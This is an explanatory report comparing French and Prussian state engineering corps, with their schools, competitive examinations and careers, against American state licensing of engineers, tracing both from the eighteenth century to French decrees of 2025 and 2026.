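# State engineering corps in France and Germany as an alternative to licensure

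## What is a state engineering corps, and how does it differ from a licence?

A state engineering corps is a body of engineers whom a government selects, trains and employs as career civil servants, traditionally to plan, build and oversee public works. The best-known example is the French Corps des Ponts et Chaussées (corps of bridges and roads). It dates to a royal order of 1716, according to the École nationale des ponts et chaussées, the school that developed to train its members. The German states, especially Prussia, recruited their own officials, called Baubeamte, for building, road and hydraulic works.

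American states instead set up boards to license engineers, beginning with Wyoming in 1907. A licence is a board's approval of an individual engineer, whoever employs them, and the board can withdraw it. Both arrangements respond to the fact that the people who pay for a bridge, or drive over it, usually cannot judge whether its designer knew how to design one. France and Prussia trained engineers and kept them on the state's payroll, while the American states controlled who could do the work.

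Lundgreen (1990), in *Engineering education in Europe and the U.S.A., 1750–1930*, attributes the divergence to bureaucracy rather than industrialisation. Lundgreen argues that the academic training of state engineers gave Continental Europe a model that England and the United States lacked. Continental schools therefore began training engineers for private firms earlier, and private engineers there sought status partly by imitating the public service. The comparison is also of some interest today because governments now hire specialists to test advanced AI systems, and can either build their own corps or approve people who work elsewhere.

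### Four things a state can control

The word "engineer" means different things in different countries. Downey and Lucena (2005) point out in *Engineering Cultures* that it can refer to the holder of a degree or to a job title, and in a licensing state it can also mean a person with legal permission. It is safer to ask exactly what a government controls. It may control the school, by running it or by deciding whether its diploma counts. It may control an examination, in which case much depends on what passing gives access to. It may control the job, as the employer. Or it may control the right to practise, so that nobody can lawfully do the work for any client without its approval.

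Attending a state engineering school did not always lead to a state career. In the eighteenth century the Ponts et Chaussées school existed to train the corps, but it also admitted "free students", many of them foreigners, who received no degree. From 1851 it also held an entrance examination for students from outside the École polytechnique, the state school that supplied the corps. The École nationale des ponts et chaussées' *How to find a Ponts et Chaussées Department engineer* separates graduates into civilians and members of the corps, and only the corps members had a state career.

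Licensure is a legal rule that only people approved by a public board may practise an occupation or sign certain work. The board normally checks schooling and sets examinations before giving approval, but it does not employ anyone to build things. A protected title is weaker because it reserves only a name, such as "ingénieur diplômé" (graduate engineer), and people without the title may still do the work. Accreditation is official approval of a school's course rather than of a person. A corps combines the school, the examination and the job, but does not restrict who may practise outside state service.

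### The corps

French law defines a corps as a group of civil servants who come under the same particular statute and are eligible for the same grades (Eymeri-Douzans, *De la souplesse dans la rigidité*, 2000). The statute takes the form of a decree. According to the *Petit lexique*, an official glossary from the Ministère de la Fonction publique, it sets the members' missions, how the state recruits them, any obligations of training or mobility, promotion and pay. Corps are not specific to engineering. Eymeri-Douzans counted about 1,700 of them in 2000, including corps of schoolteachers and police. The engineers of the Ponts et Chaussées and of the Mines stood out by rank, as the two technical corps in a group of five "grands corps" at the top of the state.

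Two features of a corps matter when comparing it with a licence. First, engineers normally enter by concours, a competitive examination that fills a fixed number of places in order of rank. Second, the law separates the grade from the post. An engineer owns the grade and keeps it except in cases of very serious misconduct, but superiors can move the engineer to another post. Membership of the corps therefore gives job security but no right to a particular post.

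(Eymeri-Douzans dates the Ponts et Chaussées corps to 1747, three decades later than the school does. The school's own history starts in that year, which probably accounts for the difference.)

The corps still exists under a longer name, having merged in 2009 with the corps for rural engineering, water and forests, according to MTES-MCT's *Le corps des ingénieurs des ponts, des eaux et des forêts (IPEF)* (2017), a ministry recruiting brochure. The Ministère de l'Action publique's *Décret no 2025-822 du 12 août 2025* (2025) now governs the merged corps together with those for armaments, mines and statistics. Recruits who enter as student engineers promise eight years of state service in return for their paid schooling. The President of the Republic confirms them in the corps by decree, most recently in the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Décret du 26 août 2026 portant nomination et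 titularisation* (2026). Their work has moved far from bridge design and, under the 2025 decree, includes designing, carrying out and evaluating public policy in fields that range from climate and housing to food.

Prussia had no corps in the strict sense. Eymeri-Douzans finds the institution only in France and, to a lesser degree, in Spain. Germany has the Beamter, an official with a public-law status that the state reserves for people who exercise public authority, while staff below them work under ordinary contracts. Prussian building officials were Beamte who qualified through state schooling and a state examination, which makes them similar enough to French state engineers for the purposes of this report.

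### The American licence

American engineering licensure began in Wyoming, where Clarence Johnston, who became state engineer in 1903, found untrained people drawing the irrigation maps that prospectors and developers needed to claim water rights. The maps were so poor that the state could hardly supervise its water. NSPE's *Professional Regulation*, a history by the National Society of Professional Engineers, credits Johnston and several colleagues with the bill that became law in 1907. It required people who presented themselves to the public as engineers or land surveyors to register, and it created a board of examiners. Montana was the last state to pass a licensing law, in 1947. Wyoming's present statute covers the work as well as the title. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Article 4*, nobody may practise professional engineering without the board's licence, subject to exceptions. The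 usual applicant has a four-year degree from a course the board approves, passes an examination in the fundamentals, works for four years with growing responsibility, and passes a further examination in principles and practice. The examinations come from a national council of the licensing boards, of which there are 69 according to NCEES's *Licensure*. Boards generally want the degree to be accredited by ABET, which assesses engineering courses. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Article 7*, the board can suspend, restrict or revoke a licence on grounds including incompetence, gross negligence and fraud, after notice and the chance of a hearing, and a court can review the decision.

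Most American engineers have no licence. NSPE puts the number of licensed engineers at more than 500,000, about 28% of the 1.8 million working in the country. The Wyoming Legislature's *Article 6* exempts federal employees acting within their jobs, state officials who carry out regulatory reviews, and utility and telecommunications companies that the state's public service commission regulates. It also exempts people who work under a licensed engineer, provided that engineer takes charge of the final documents. The exemption for federal employees follows the reasoning of a corps, in that Wyoming leaves the national government to judge the competence of the engineers it employs.

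### What the examinations were for

French and German engineers sat many examinations for state posts, which differed from licensing examinations in purpose. Anyone who reaches the standard in a licensing examination and meets the other conditions can have a licence, whereas a French concours fills a fixed number of places. If a ministry offers twenty places, the candidate ranked twenty-first gets no post in the corps but can still design bridges for a private firm. Eymeri-Douzans notes that the ranking also binds the administration, which must appoint the successful candidates in order of merit, to the posts they have chosen. In Germany the Staatsprüfung, or state examination, likewise tested candidates for higher technical office.

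France has a state examination for working engineers, including those in private firms, but it leads to a title rather than a licence. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Guide IDPE 2026* (2026) describes it as a way for people who do an engineer's job without an engineer's diploma to become "ingénieur diplômé par l'État", under a law of 1934, on the strength of their professional experience. Those who never sit it can keep doing the same job and even call themselves "ingénieur", since French law protects only the longer title. The state has been wary of anything closer to a certificate of current competence. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, a minister refused to enter a "professional engineer" certificate in the official register of qualifications, arguing that credentials awarded by peers differ from registrable ones in how people acquire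 them, how long they last and how people use them.

Québec licenses engineers much as the American states do, and its licensing body, the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, has a mutual recognition agreement with two French organisations, revised in 2020. The *Arrangement en vue de la reconnaissance mutuelle des qualifications professionnelles* records that Québec reserves both a title and the practice of engineering, while France reserves only a title, which depends on an accredited diploma. The terms are therefore unequal. A Québec engineer who moves to France gains the right to use the words "ingénieur diplômé", followed by the name and location of the school. A French graduate who moves to Québec must take a course of up to 30 hours on law, ethics and professional standards, pass an examination on it, and complete 24 months of supervised practice unless earlier experience has already supplied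 the skills. The reason given in the agreement is that French engineers become fit for independent work after the diploma, and no French authority supervises that period or certifies its result.

The French diploma is still demanding. According to a ministerial answer from the Assemblée nationale, the protected title requires five years of study after the baccalauréat, and the Commission des titres d'ingénieur, the French accrediting body, evaluates every school that awards it. But this evaluation covers the school, and individual engineers face no further review after they graduate.

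### The systems side by side

The Prussian row below describes the nineteenth century. The others describe current rules.

| | Who teaches | Who examines | Who employs | What the law reserves | Who can punish bad work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American licensed engineer | A university, usually on an accredited course | The state board, using national examinations | Any employer, or the engineer's own practice | The practice of professional engineering, with exemptions | The state board, up to loss of the licence |
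| French corps engineer | The École polytechnique or another selective school, then the corps's own training | The state, by concours or by rank on leaving the École polytechnique | The state | Membership of the corps | The state as employer; the minister imposes the lighter penalties |
| French "ingénieur diplômé" | A school with an accredited course | The school; the state, for experienced candidates without the diploma | Any employer | The title | No licensing board; an employer or a court |
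| Prussian building official | The state building academy in Berlin, later a Technische Hochschule (state technical college) | State examiners | The Prussian state | Higher technical posts | The state as employer |

When a public authority wants a road bridge, for example, the systems differ in who must approve the person who designs it.

In Wyoming, a licensing board decides who may practise as a professional engineer. Article 6 requires a professional engineer to prepare the plans for state and local public works, or personally direct their preparation, and requires a professional engineer to supervise construction. An unlicensed graduate can do the calculations. The licensed engineer then seals, signs and dates the final drawings, certifying that he or she was in charge of the work and is competent in the subject. The state official who reviews the drawings may be unlicensed.

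When the French state corps designed its own road bridges, the engineer who designed a bridge needed no separate approval. The state had already ranked, schooled and appointed that engineer, and designing the bridge was part of the job. Senior engineers in the corps could correct the drawings or give the job to someone else. Similarly, in Prussia, officials who had passed the state examination designed the bridges on state roads, and their superiors answered for the result.

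When a French town hires a private consultancy, no public authority has to approve the designer. The consultancy may well choose an "ingénieur diplômé", and the town may insist on one, but the law does not require it. Any protection for the public has to come from checks on the design and from the firm's liability.

The systems also differ in how they treat an engineer who has proved incompetent. In Wyoming, an engineer whose licence is revoked cannot do licensed work for any client in the state, and Article 7 makes discipline in another jurisdiction a ground for discipline in Wyoming. A French minister or a Prussian superior could end an engineer's career in the public service but had no licence to revoke, so the engineer could still design bridges for a private client.

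## How did France select, train and employ its state engineers?

The French crown employed road and bridge engineers before it had a corps of them. In November 1713 the royal council created the post of inspector general to check what engineers designed and built in the provinces, and eleven men soon held it. The historian Stéphane Blond explains in *2016 Tricentenaire des Ponts et Chaussées* (2016), a special issue of the environment ministry's history review, Pour mémoire, that the crown wanted to reduce building faults and neglect of maintenance.

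The corps began with an order of 1 February 1716, which dismissed all the inspectors general and all twenty-two engineers and set up a cheaper staff with four ranks instead of two.

| Yearly pay in livres | Until the end of 1715 | From January 1716 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | 11 posts at 6,000 | 1 post at 3,000 |
| Architect and first engineer | none | 1 post at 2,000 |
| Inspector | none | 3 posts at 2,000 |
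| Engineer | 22 posts, most at 2,400 | 21 posts at 1,800 |
| Travel | included in inspectors' pay | 9,000 in all |
| Total | 117,900 | 57,800 |

The main purpose was to save money after a long war had strained the royal finances. The crown could dismiss its whole engineering staff at once because they held commissions, which lasted only as long as the king wished, rather than royal offices, which their holders owned. Corps members gained the job security they have today only later.

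Blond still regards the order as the founding act of the corps, because it gave the engineers a central technical leadership for the first time. The inspector general supervised public works throughout the kingdom, and the first engineer, Jacques Gabriel, directed the men in the provinces. Provinces that managed their own taxes stayed outside the scheme and appointed their own engineers. The order did not provide for training. The crown generally recruited people who had learned their trade in civil or military architecture. Gabriel, for example, was an architect's son who had studied under the architect Jules Hardouin-Mansart.

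### A school to staff a map

In 1743 Daniel-Charles Trudaine, a senior finance official, took charge of roads and bridges. The following year he set up the Bureau des dessinateurs du Roi, a royal drawing office, to survey and plan the kingdom's roads in a series of maps now known as the Atlas de Trudaine. According to *Students and engineers*, a history on the École des ponts et chaussées' heritage site, the young corps had too few engineers to produce the maps, so the office had to train new ones. In 1747 Trudaine gave this task to Jean-Rodolphe Perronet, the engineer for the district of Alençon, who ran the resulting school until his death in 1794.

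Students counted as state employees from the start. They worked at the road sites while the atlas was in progress and at other construction sites once it was complete, so the state used their labour while they learned. This fieldwork took up about a third of their schooling, according to the École des ponts et chaussées' *Teaching and research*.

The school had about fifty students, and its only teachers were some well-known architects who taught architecture. The students read reference books that Perronet recommended, and the more advanced students taught the others geometry, algebra, calculus, mechanics and hydraulics. Three times a year the students competed in examinations on these subjects.

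Perronet chose the entrants himself by interview. Ayel, in *The French Grandes Écoles*, compares this with the army's engineering school at Mézières, founded in 1748, which took only aristocrats and admitted about a quarter of the candidates who sat its difficult mathematical examination. At Perronet's school the harder test came after entry. According to the École nationale des ponts et chaussées' *The School in History*, the school assessed students on their work rate, previous studies, outside courses, yearly field assignments, classes taught and examination results. Students could take four to twelve years to finish, so slow progress probably delayed a student's career rather than ending it.

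Mutual teaching was cheap, and it gave future engineers practice in explaining technical work to juniors. But it depended on keeping the best students, and when they left for the army during the Revolution, the school could no longer train those who remained.

### Polytechnique takes over selection

The army's engineering school was in difficulty too, and at the end of 1793 the government told the Ponts school to train military engineers as well as civil ones. Perronet's successor, Jacques-Élie Lamblardie, then proposed a separate preparatory school to teach the sciences all engineers needed. It opened in 1794 as the École centrale des travaux publics and soon became the École polytechnique. Its founders intended it to replace the existing engineering schools, but the Ponts school survived as a "school of application", where Polytechnique graduates learned to design and build.

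Perronet had interviewed candidates for one corps, whereas Polytechnique held a competitive examination for all candidates, taught the successful ones together, and ranked them at the end. Several corps could then recruit from one list, and the ranking mattered more than any single examiner's opinion.

Gaspard de Prony became director of the Ponts school in 1798 and ended mutual teaching. A decree of 25 August 1804 gave the school three professors and a governing council, which met monthly to follow the progress of sixty students. The council included the professors, three inspectors general and a chief engineer, so students were judged largely by senior officers of the corps they hoped to join.

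Ayel argues that the Revolution made theory the most important part of an engineer's education, with a strong emphasis on mathematics and abstraction. This is true of the training as a whole, because every corps student now spent his first years at Polytechnique, but the Ponts school itself remained quite practical. Its students still went on yearly work campaigns, and from the 1870s they attended sessions on pile driving, stone cutting, timber framing and the strength of materials in a purpose-built workshop.

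### A student's route through the system

Henri Becquerel, who shared the 1903 Nobel Prize with Pierre and Marie Curie, began his career on the standard path for a Ponts engineer. He entered Polytechnique in 1872, moved to the Ponts school in 1874, and became an engineer of the corps in 1877 and chief engineer in 1894.

Selection began with the concours, the competitive entrance exam for the École Polytechnique, which rewarded mathematics above all. A candidate who failed it had little hope of joining the corps directly, but after 1851 he could still train at the École des Ponts et Chaussées as a civilian.

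Two years later, students chose their service in order of final class rank. Those near the top could take one of the few places in Mines or Ponts, and those lower down took what remained, often a commission in the artillery. The system tested general scientific ability but not aptitude for building, which became clear only later. Under rules of 1832 and 1834, a Polytechnique graduate who missed the Ponts corps could still attend lectures at the Ponts school as a "free student" and collect the printed notes, but this gave him neither the degree nor a career in the corps.

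Becquerel's class at the Ponts school studied applied mechanics, which then included hydraulics and the strength of materials, together with architecture and the construction of roads, bridges, ports and railways. The school had also taught administrative law since 1831 and political economy since 1847, because its graduates would spend much of their time on contracts, budgets and disputes. Léon Aucoc lectured there while he headed a section of the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, and published his lectures as *Conférences sur l'administration*. The second volume covers the rules for carrying out public works and opens with the powers of the Ponts engineers.

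After 1851 a second council, the Conseil de perfectionnement, supervised examinations and drew up a provisional ranking of the students and a list of awards. Students who had already secured entry to the corps therefore still competed for position within it.

A new graduate began as an ordinary engineer, a rank with several classes, and could rise to chief engineer and then inspector. Becquerel waited seventeen years to become chief engineer. Grade was separate from post, which let him stay in the corps and win promotion while he built a second career as a physicist in Paris.

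*Conducteurs*, the technicians who assisted the engineers, could also become engineers, though more slowly. They entered public service through their own examination. Some reached engineer's rank without attending the École nationale des ponts et chaussées, according to the school, and in the mid-nineteenth century it created a special examination for others. A decree of 1890 also opened the civilian entrance competition to conducteurs with six years' work experience.

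### Control after graduation

Senior engineers in the French corps checked the work of junior engineers throughout their careers, whereas a licensing board no longer sees most engineers' daily work once it has approved them.

Every Sunday from 1747, Trudaine held a meeting at his house where the inspectors and the leading engineers who lived in Paris discussed proposed works, inspectors' reports and administrative measures. Perronet, who also ran the school, wrote up the meetings as secretary, sometimes with drawings. He could therefore see which mistakes engineers were making and teach the next class to avoid them, although finding out how often he did so would require checking the surviving journals.

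The meetings grew into a permanent institution. The archivists Vincent Doom and Stéphane Rodriguez-Spolti report in Pour mémoire that revolutionary laws of 1791 gave the assembly a legal footing and that it took the name Conseil général des ponts et chaussées (general council of bridges and roads) in 1804. Under a decree that year, the council gave opinions on projects and plans officials submitted, and on technical and accounting questions. The government had to consult it on disputes that the Conseil d'État or the minister was to decide. The decree also split the Empire into eighteen divisions with their own inspectors.

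The council advised the minister, who made the decisions. From 1832 the minister was also its president, which gave its opinions more weight inside the administration but made it hard to call the council independent of the government. By 1899 specialist sections handled routine projects at weekly meetings, and the minister sent important projects to the full council. The council's archive runs to nearly 2,500 registers for the years 1743 to 1988, so review was clearly a regular part of its work. A council for public works, set up during the First World War, competed with it on technical matters until the 1920s, but the general council remained dominant in appointments, promotion and discipline.

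The strength of this arrangement was that reviewers knew the work, but they had attended the same schools as the designers and learned the same methods, so they could make the same errors. Navier's suspension bridge in Paris and the Bouzey dam, which a later section examines, both went wrong within this system.

The administration reviewed designs one at a time but used written instructions for matters that concerned every engineer. In 1737 and 1738 the first inspector general, Lahite, drafted rules on forced road labour and on the form of specifications for bridges and similar structures. Further instructions in the 1740s defined the duties of each rank. In the nineteenth century ministers used circulars, including one of 23 November 1899 that set out how the general council's sections should meet.

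Engineers also learned from each other through the *Annales des ponts et chaussées*, a journal first published in 1831. The school had no official research programme for its first century, and engineers who wanted to investigate a problem did so on their own initiative. They could publish their results in the *Annales*, such as tests of a new cement or observations of a settling foundation, for colleagues across the country to read. Engineers didn't have to follow articles as they did circulars, but articles could spread new methods before any official rule existed.

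The school's chemistry laboratory began testing for the public works department in 1850, and a workshop that opened in Paris the following year had examined about 14,200 samples of building materials by 1867. The school also kept a central store of precision instruments for state engineers. Engineers in distant departments could therefore use a national laboratory and equipment they could hardly have afforded themselves.

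The general council could sit as a committee on staff matters, especially discipline, so the senior engineers who judged projects also had a say in their colleagues' careers. This gave an ambitious engineer a strong reason to take their criticism seriously, and probably also a reason to avoid criticising their work.

### The parallel corps for mines

France organised its mining engineers in much the same way. Napoleon's decree of 18 November 1810 (Annales des Mines, *Décret contenant Organisation du Corps impérial des Ingénieurs des Mines*) set six grades: student, aspirant, ordinary engineer, chief engineer, divisional inspector and inspector general. The aspirant was a probationer between school and a full post. One man in the registers of the Annales des Mines was working in the School of Mines' collections in May 1844, became an aspirant in September 1845, and became an ordinary engineer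 of the second class about seventeen months later, in February 1847.

The Corps des Mines now comes under the economy minister, and its work covers energy, industrial safety, information technology, banking and insurance. The Journal officiel's *Décret no 2025-822 du 12 août 2025 portant dispositions statutaires communes* (2025) requires Polytechnique to supply more than half but less than 80% of the corps's student engineers. The others come from the écoles normales supérieures, which traditionally train academics, and from three engineering schools (Mines de Paris, Télécom Paris and CentraleSupélec). The corps's student engineers owe the state eight years of service, the same as Ponts students.

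### What outsiders could do with the training

Free students had attended the Ponts school since its beginning but had no official recognition until 1825. The foreigners among them usually came on the recommendation of an embassy or a prominent person in their home country. At first they could only listen to lectures from the back of the room. As their numbers grew, they gained the right to take examinations, and some, including Polish refugees, received a quarterly allowance.

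The external students who entered by examination from 1851 did better, because they followed the normal course and took a diploma. They found the lectures difficult without the mathematics taught at Polytechnique, and the school set up preparatory classes for them in 1875. Most of them were foreigners until about 1879, since ambitious French students still preferred Polytechnique and the corps.

Many civilian graduates of the École des ponts et chaussées joined private companies, and several of the foreign graduates had distinguished careers in their own countries. For a long time the corps controlled who could use its name more strictly than who could do its kind of work. The school's civilian graduates could call themselves "civil construction engineers" from 1894, but could not use the title of École des ponts et chaussées engineer until 1934. Private employers could also recruit from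 other schools, such as the École centrale, where Gustave Eiffel trained. Its graduates often did similar work to the Ponts engineers, for example on the railways.

Women did not enter by either route until much later. In 1920 the school's council decided that nothing prevented it from admitting them, and several took the entrance examination without success over the next decade. The council reversed itself in the 1930s, arguing that "it takes men to manage construction sites". Marie-France Clugnet entered as a civilian student in 1959 and graduated in 1962. Polytechnique, which supplied most of the corps's members, did not admit women until 1972, and this delayed their entry to the corps. Nicole Gontier, the first woman among the corps students, graduated in 1977.

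### The corps in 2026

The general council kept its name until 2008, when a council for the environment and sustainable development replaced it. The corps took its present form through a merger in 2009, and its recruits now come from a wider range of schools. The Journal officiel's *Arrêté du 7 juillet 2026 portant nomination* (2026) lists the 45 student engineers whom ministers appointed from 1 September 2026. Of these, 22 (49%) came from Polytechnique, 11 from AgroParisTech (the state school of agriculture and life sciences), three from the École normale supérieure and nine from other scientific schools.

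Polytechnique graduates still enter by class rank and stated preference, while students from the other schools sit competitions. Under the 2025 decree, Polytechnique can provide at most 60% of the student engineers, and Polytechnique, AgroParisTech and the écoles normales supérieures must together provide at least 75%. The previous statute, summarised in the Ministère de l'Agriculture's *Ingénieurs des ponts, des eaux et des forêts* (2025), set that joint minimum at 80%.

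Students fill only some of the places each year. Serving officials must receive between 28% and 40% of all places, through an internal competition or a promotion list, and people with doctorates have a separate competition. The 2025 decree made the corps easier to join in mid-career. Previously, the internal competition was open only to members of seven state engineering and research corps with five years' service. Now many kinds of senior public employees can compete after four years. A new competition is open to people with six years' relevant experience, which can be from the private sector.

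Student engineers train for up to two years at the Ponts school and AgroParisTech. The Journal officiel's *Arrêté du 17 juin 2026 relatif à la formation des ingénieurs-élèves* (2026) sets out the current course. The first year leads to an engineering diploma in one of the corps's fields, and students who already have such a diploma can skip it. The second year prepares students for public office and includes work placements, law, finance, management and a programme shared with other future senior officials. Each student has an individual plan, which must take account of the ministries' needs and the student's ambitions.

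A committee checks that students have met the objectives before the state confirms them in the corps. The August 2026 decree (Journal officiel, 2026) cites the two schools' joint record of 3 August and the orders that appointed students in July 2024 and July 2025. The students it confirmed had therefore spent one or two years in training.

Students who do not pass can receive up to one more year. Otherwise the ministers dismiss them or, if they were already officials, return them to their previous administration. Students must repay their study costs and the salary they have received if they resign more than three months into the course, or if the state expels them for any reason other than physical unfitness.

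The eight years of service start at confirmation, so time at school does not count towards them. An engineer may leave early, for example to move into industry, but then owes a sum that depends on the years already served, the cost of the studies and the pay received before confirmation. Service on secondment counts towards the eight years if the engineer remains a state official.

The 2025 decree is part of a wider reform of the senior civil service that began with a 2021 ordinance. The government had already created a single body of general administrators, the *administrateurs de l'État*, and it has now applied the same career structure to the four technical corps. A joint committee attached to the prime minister and the civil service minister brings together the corps' recruitment needs and oversees the consistency of their pay. The Ponts corps keeps its own head, a senior engineer whom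 ministers appoint for three years and can reappoint once, but the ministers make decisions about careers.

Engineers are promoted by selection from a yearly list. An engineer can become a chief engineer after six years' service and a general engineer after sixteen, and must spend a period in a different position before each promotion. The earlier statute had similar service requirements but did not require engineers to change positions. This requirement favours breadth and may make it harder for an engineer to spend a whole career on one subject, such as bridges or dams.

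The June 2026 order also leaves room for specialists by letting students prepare for a doctorate after the course, often in their first post. The stated reason is that the corps's responsibilities require some members to have research training.

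## How did the German states train and examine engineers for public office?

Prussia, like France about half a century earlier, created a central building authority first and then opened a school to staff it. Local offices in the provinces handled state building until 1770, when the government set up the Oberbaudepartement (upper building department) in Berlin to give them common rules and inspect their work. The Bauakademie (building academy) followed in 1799. *Staatsaffäre Architektur* (Nägelke and Welzbacher, 2024), a history of the Prussian and German building administrations, describes the academy as a way to give future officials a common outlook and methods.

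The academy trained surveyors, civil and hydraulic engineers and building craftsmen, mainly for royal service, and did not distinguish between architects and engineers. Unlike the École polytechnique, it taught no chemistry and little higher mathematics.

### From surveyor to building inspector

In 1831 a new director, Christian Peter Wilhelm Beuth, reorganised the academy as the Allgemeine Bauschule (general building school). Salge translates and annotates that year's rules in *Regulations for the Allgemeine Bauschule*. Under these rules, a future official advanced in stages and took an examination at each one.

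A candidate first qualified as a surveyor. The school tested his surveying again in public on entry, even if he had already passed the official examination. He then took a two-year course to become a Land- und Wegebaumeister, a master builder for rural buildings and roads. Students had 30 to 41 hours of classes a week, in subjects that included physics, geometry, statics, hydraulics, botany, landscape drawing and the monuments of antiquity. The last semester covered cost estimates, site management and road construction.

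After the course, students did practical work on building sites and then took an examination before the Oberbaudeputation, the successor to the Oberbaudepartement. A master builder who wanted to become a building inspector returned to the school for a third year, which included complex machinery, urban architecture and advanced hydraulic engineering, and then took another examination before the Oberbaudeputation. The full training took at least five or six years. Theodor Weishaupt, later a senior ministry official, entered the school in 1836, left in 1839 and passed the inspector's examination in 1843.

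From 1836 the school and its examiners shared a building, with classrooms on the second floor and the Oberbaudeputation on the third. Its architect, Karl Friedrich Schinkel, also headed the Oberbaudeputation. Candidates for the state examination didn't have to attend the Berlin school. Someone who had trained elsewhere, for example at Munich's art academy, could sit it too, although the minister promised to prefer Berlin students who had earned the school's recommendation in hiring.

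The French state paid its corps students, while Prussian students paid fees. They owed 10 thalers for matriculation and 30 for each semester, so the two-year course cost 130 thalers and the full three years 190. Salge estimates that these sums would have supported a family of four at a minimum standard of living for twelve to eighteen months. Enrolment fell from 99 in the academy's last semester to 32 in 1832–33 and 26 in 1835–36, probably in part because of the stricter rules. It recovered to 202 by 1849, when the school took back its old name.

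Architects and engineers received the same training for a long time. In 1867 the central building authority voted by a large majority to keep it that way. K.E.O. Fritsch, who edited the weekly paper of the Berlin architects' association, protested that no other great nation in Europe still had such an arrangement in the age of railways and telegraphs.

### The Prussian rules of 1906

By the early twentieth century Prussia had separated the branches and settled on a standard sequence. The minister of public works set it out in rules of 1 April 1906, published in the *Amtsblatt der Königlichen Regierung zu Düsseldorf* (1906), a district gazette. A candidate first studied at a Technische Hochschule (technical college) and earned the degree of Diplomingenieur (graduate engineer). He then worked as a state trainee and sat the state examination in Berlin. Successful candidates for state service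 received the title Regierungsbaumeister (government master builder).

Before 1906, candidates sat two state examinations, one before the traineeship and one after it. Under the 1900 rules, state examining offices in Aachen, Berlin and Hanover held the "first main examination". From 1906 the college diploma replaced this examination, so the state relied on its own colleges to test theory and continued to hold the final examination itself.

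The ministry trained engineers in four branches: buildings, waterways and roads, railways, and mechanical engineering. It limited the number of trainees with a prospect of a state post to those it expected to need, but could admit others without that prospect if its officials had time to train them properly. Every applicant had to supply his certificates, a doctor's report and official proof that he had the means to live according to his station for four years. Future railway, waterway and mechanical engineers also had to show that they could tell colours apart.

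The table shows the stages for an engineer in waterways and roads.

| Stage | Length | Work | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 12 months | Preparing and running construction work, workshop production, designs, cost estimates, surveying | None |
| Construction | At least 18 months | Helping to direct building projects | Possible, if funds allowed |
| Local building office | 3 months | Correspondence, files, tenders, accounts | None |
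| Provincial authority | 3 months | Administration, checking designs and estimates | None |
| Design at home | Up to 4 months | A full design with drawings and a written justification | None |
| Supervised papers | 3 days | Smaller problems from different parts of the field | None |
| Oral examination | 2 days | Five subjects | None |

The trainee kept a record of his work, which his supervisor checked every month. Each supervisor also wrote a report on him, which a technical official at the provincial authority had to confirm. With permission, the trainee could spend some or all of the construction stage with a private architect or engineer. Mechanical engineers had a shorter traineeship of at least two years and three months. It began with at least three months on locomotives, after which they had to pass the engine driver's examination.

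The examining office set a brief for the design, which the trainee completed at home, declaring in his own handwriting that he had worked without help. If his design was good enough, he went on to the supervised papers and the oral exam. In waterways and roads, the oral covered hydraulic engineering, town engineering and railways, bridges, machinery, and administration. The bridge section required him to be able to design and calculate fixed and movable bridges of every kind. For administration, he needed exact knowledge of waterways law, along with the main building regulations, worker-protection laws, and the rules for tenders and accounts.

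A trainee could repeat a failed stage once, but had to leave the state service after a second failure. The minister could bar anyone who cheated, temporarily or permanently.

The Prussian state examination came after three years of practical work and required a complete design, so it tested more of what the job involved than the French entrance examination and class ranking did. But a candidate had to support himself for years before he knew whether he had a career.

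### What a pass was worth

The examination made an engineer eligible for higher technical office and gave him a title, but it did not guarantee him a job. A new Regierungsbaumeister had to go wherever the minister sent him and received paid work only when there was some. Whether he obtained a permanent post depended on vacancies, his ability and his conduct. The minister could dismiss him if he proved unsuitable. After he had served five years, the minister could make his appointment irrevocable, which brought a pension and meant that only disciplinary proceedings could remove him.

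The minister could also choose to grant the title to engineers who had trained without the prospect of a post. Once they left the service, they had to add "a. D." (*außer Dienst*, out of service) to the title. Anyone who passed the examination but did not receive the title could call himself a "state-examined master builder". These titles may well have impressed private clients.

The examination did not give anyone an exclusive right to design. Many architects who had trained at the Bauakademie worked privately, some of them because the state would not or could not employ them. Nägelke and Welzbacher give the example of Friedrich Hitzig, who could not enter state service because he was Jewish. He set up in private practice and won the competition for the Berlin stock exchange in 1859. The state also used private architects such as Gustav Knoblauch, who designed its teacher-training colleges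 in Kyritz, Verden and several other towns in the 1870s.

Some private builders did take an official test in their trade, but the committee that examined them had no part in the examination for public office. Under the 1831 rules, a builder or millwright who wanted to attend the Berlin school had to show that he had completed an apprenticeship and that a legal examining committee had found him fit to run his own business.

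Superiors still reviewed the designs of officials who had passed the state examination. Provincial officials designed small buildings themselves but had to send Berlin the plans and estimates for any building above a certain cost, which the ministry set at 50,000 marks in 1911. For large projects such as railway stations and courts, Berlin usually prepared a preliminary design and local officials worked out the rest. In 1821 Schinkel complained to his minister that reviews and other official duties kept him from his art. Historians long thought he had designed a department store for Berlin because he had signed a drawing of it from 1826–27, but the archivist Reinhart Strecke showed from the files that Schinkel had signed it as the reviewer.

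Prussia could select engineers only from the people who reached the state examination. McClelland (1982), in *Professionalization and higher education in Germany*, argues that the cost of study and the unpaid training that followed kept nearly all poor people out of the professions. Nägelke and Welzbacher find that the building service recruited largely from its own families, and that names such as Gilly, Eytelwein, Busse and Endell recur over the decades. They describe outsiders as exceptions that the service had neither planned for nor wanted. Women could not enter before Prussian universities opened to them in 1908. The examination may have tested competence well, but it cannot show that Prussia had found its most capable engineers.

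### Schools in other states

Germany consisted of dozens of states for most of this period, and each ran its own technical education. König (2016), in *Education and Social Standing*, a history of German engineers, reports that every large and medium-sized state founded technical schools in the 1820s and 1830s, including those in Munich (1827) and Dresden (1828). Most began at the level of trade schools and later became technical universities.

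Other states had their own examinations. The *Bestimmungen über die Staatsprüfungen im Baufache* (1892), from Stuttgart, the capital of Württemberg, set out a preliminary examination in mathematics and science, followed by two state examinations covering building, civil engineering and mechanical engineering. Some governments agreed to recognise engineering qualifications from other states. By 1906 Prussia accepted diplomas from the technical colleges in Braunschweig and Darmstadt for its examination and higher service, and Braunschweig and Hesse accepted Prussian diplomas in return.

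Governments had founded the new schools to help their industries catch up with Britain's. König argues that, with a few exceptions, the schools contributed little to industrialisation because most early graduates entered public service. Industrial firms continued to recruit engineers from their own craft workers, who had learned the job in the workshop. The schools became an important source of engineers for industry only after German unification in 1871. This is good evidence of where the graduates worked but weaker evidence that the schools did little for industry, since graduates in public service built roads, canals and railways that manufacturers used.

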